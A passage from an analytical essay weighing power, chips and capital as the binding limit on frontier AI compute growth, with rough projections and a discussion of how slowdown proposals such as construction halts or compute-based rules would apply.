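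share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

Developers have other partial substitutes, including on-site power plants, flexible grid service and training across several campuses. Each has drawbacks, but together with rented computing they make the fourth premise false for any one developer in the next few years. The premise is closer to true for the industry as a whole, because renting moves computing capacity between companies without adding to the total.

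### Three rival views

#### Power

The slowest-growing input to AI computing isn't necessarily the scarcest. A Stanford course page calls energy the current bottleneck on the grounds that usable computing grows only as fast as its weakest link, and it puts growth at 15% a year for energy capacity, 45% for chip production and 310% for demand. But a grid that grows slowly can still supply a small user that grows quickly, and 30 GW of AI data centres would use only about 6% of average American generation.

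The long waits for a grid connection, the local votes against data centres and the smaller-than-expected sites projected for 2028 are better evidence that power limits frontier AI. They bear more on 2028 and after than on 2026, and more on where the largest campus can go than on how much computing the industry has in total.

#### Chips and memory

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects logic and memory chips to be the limit on frontier AI by 2030. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview, he said that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem" because the country can add 20 GW a year with gas plants, restarted reactors and grid upgrades.

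Epoch AI expects the world's AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would buy about 26 GW of IT power at $38 billion per gigawatt. Twenty gigawatts of new US supply would run 14 to 17 GW of IT power, so the US could host more than half of the total. If investment kept growing by 70% a year, 20 GW would soon be too little. Patel's view is consistent with these figures only if chip supply stops investment from growing that fast, as TSMC's forecast for 2027 suggests. The weakest part of this rough check is the 20 GW figure, which depends on turbines, transformers and local consent arriving on time.

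#### Capital

The Information published a sponsored panel of neocloud executives under a headline calling capital the real bottleneck, but two of the speakers gave reasons to doubt it. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said there would always be money for contracts with investment-grade customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda called the difficulty "more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and demand arrives much faster. The autumn's failed and repriced bond sales are better evidence than the panel that capital limits neoclouds without a strong guarantor.

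Capital is a stronger candidate than sites or power for what limits frontier AI at the end of the decade. Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's computing, they can quadruple their own each year only if the industry quadruples its output of new computing each year. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI has sharply accelerated economic growth by then.

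### Forecasts and proposals to slow down

If power is the limit, forecasters can see growth coming about two years ahead by counting sites under construction. The largest site's computing would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 3.3 a year if its power grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 and computing per megawatt rose by 40%. If chips are the limit, packaging and memory output are better guides, and they suggest that new computing will roughly double in 2027. If money is the limit, growth could slow within months of a fall in revenue or a loss of confidence among lenders. None of these limits implies that progress would stop, since even with flat spending the stock of computing would grow for years and chips would keep improving.

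What limits frontier AI also affects which proposals for pacing it could work. A halt on new data centres would slow frontier developers only after the sites now under construction had opened, and until then developers could rent from others. A limit on chip production would reach almost every developer through TSMC, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation. Dario Amodei's proposed wait between models would work the same way whichever input is scarce. Any rule based on how much computing power a developer has would need to count rented chips as well as owned ones. A rule that counted only owned chips would have missed Anthropic's gain from Colossus 1.
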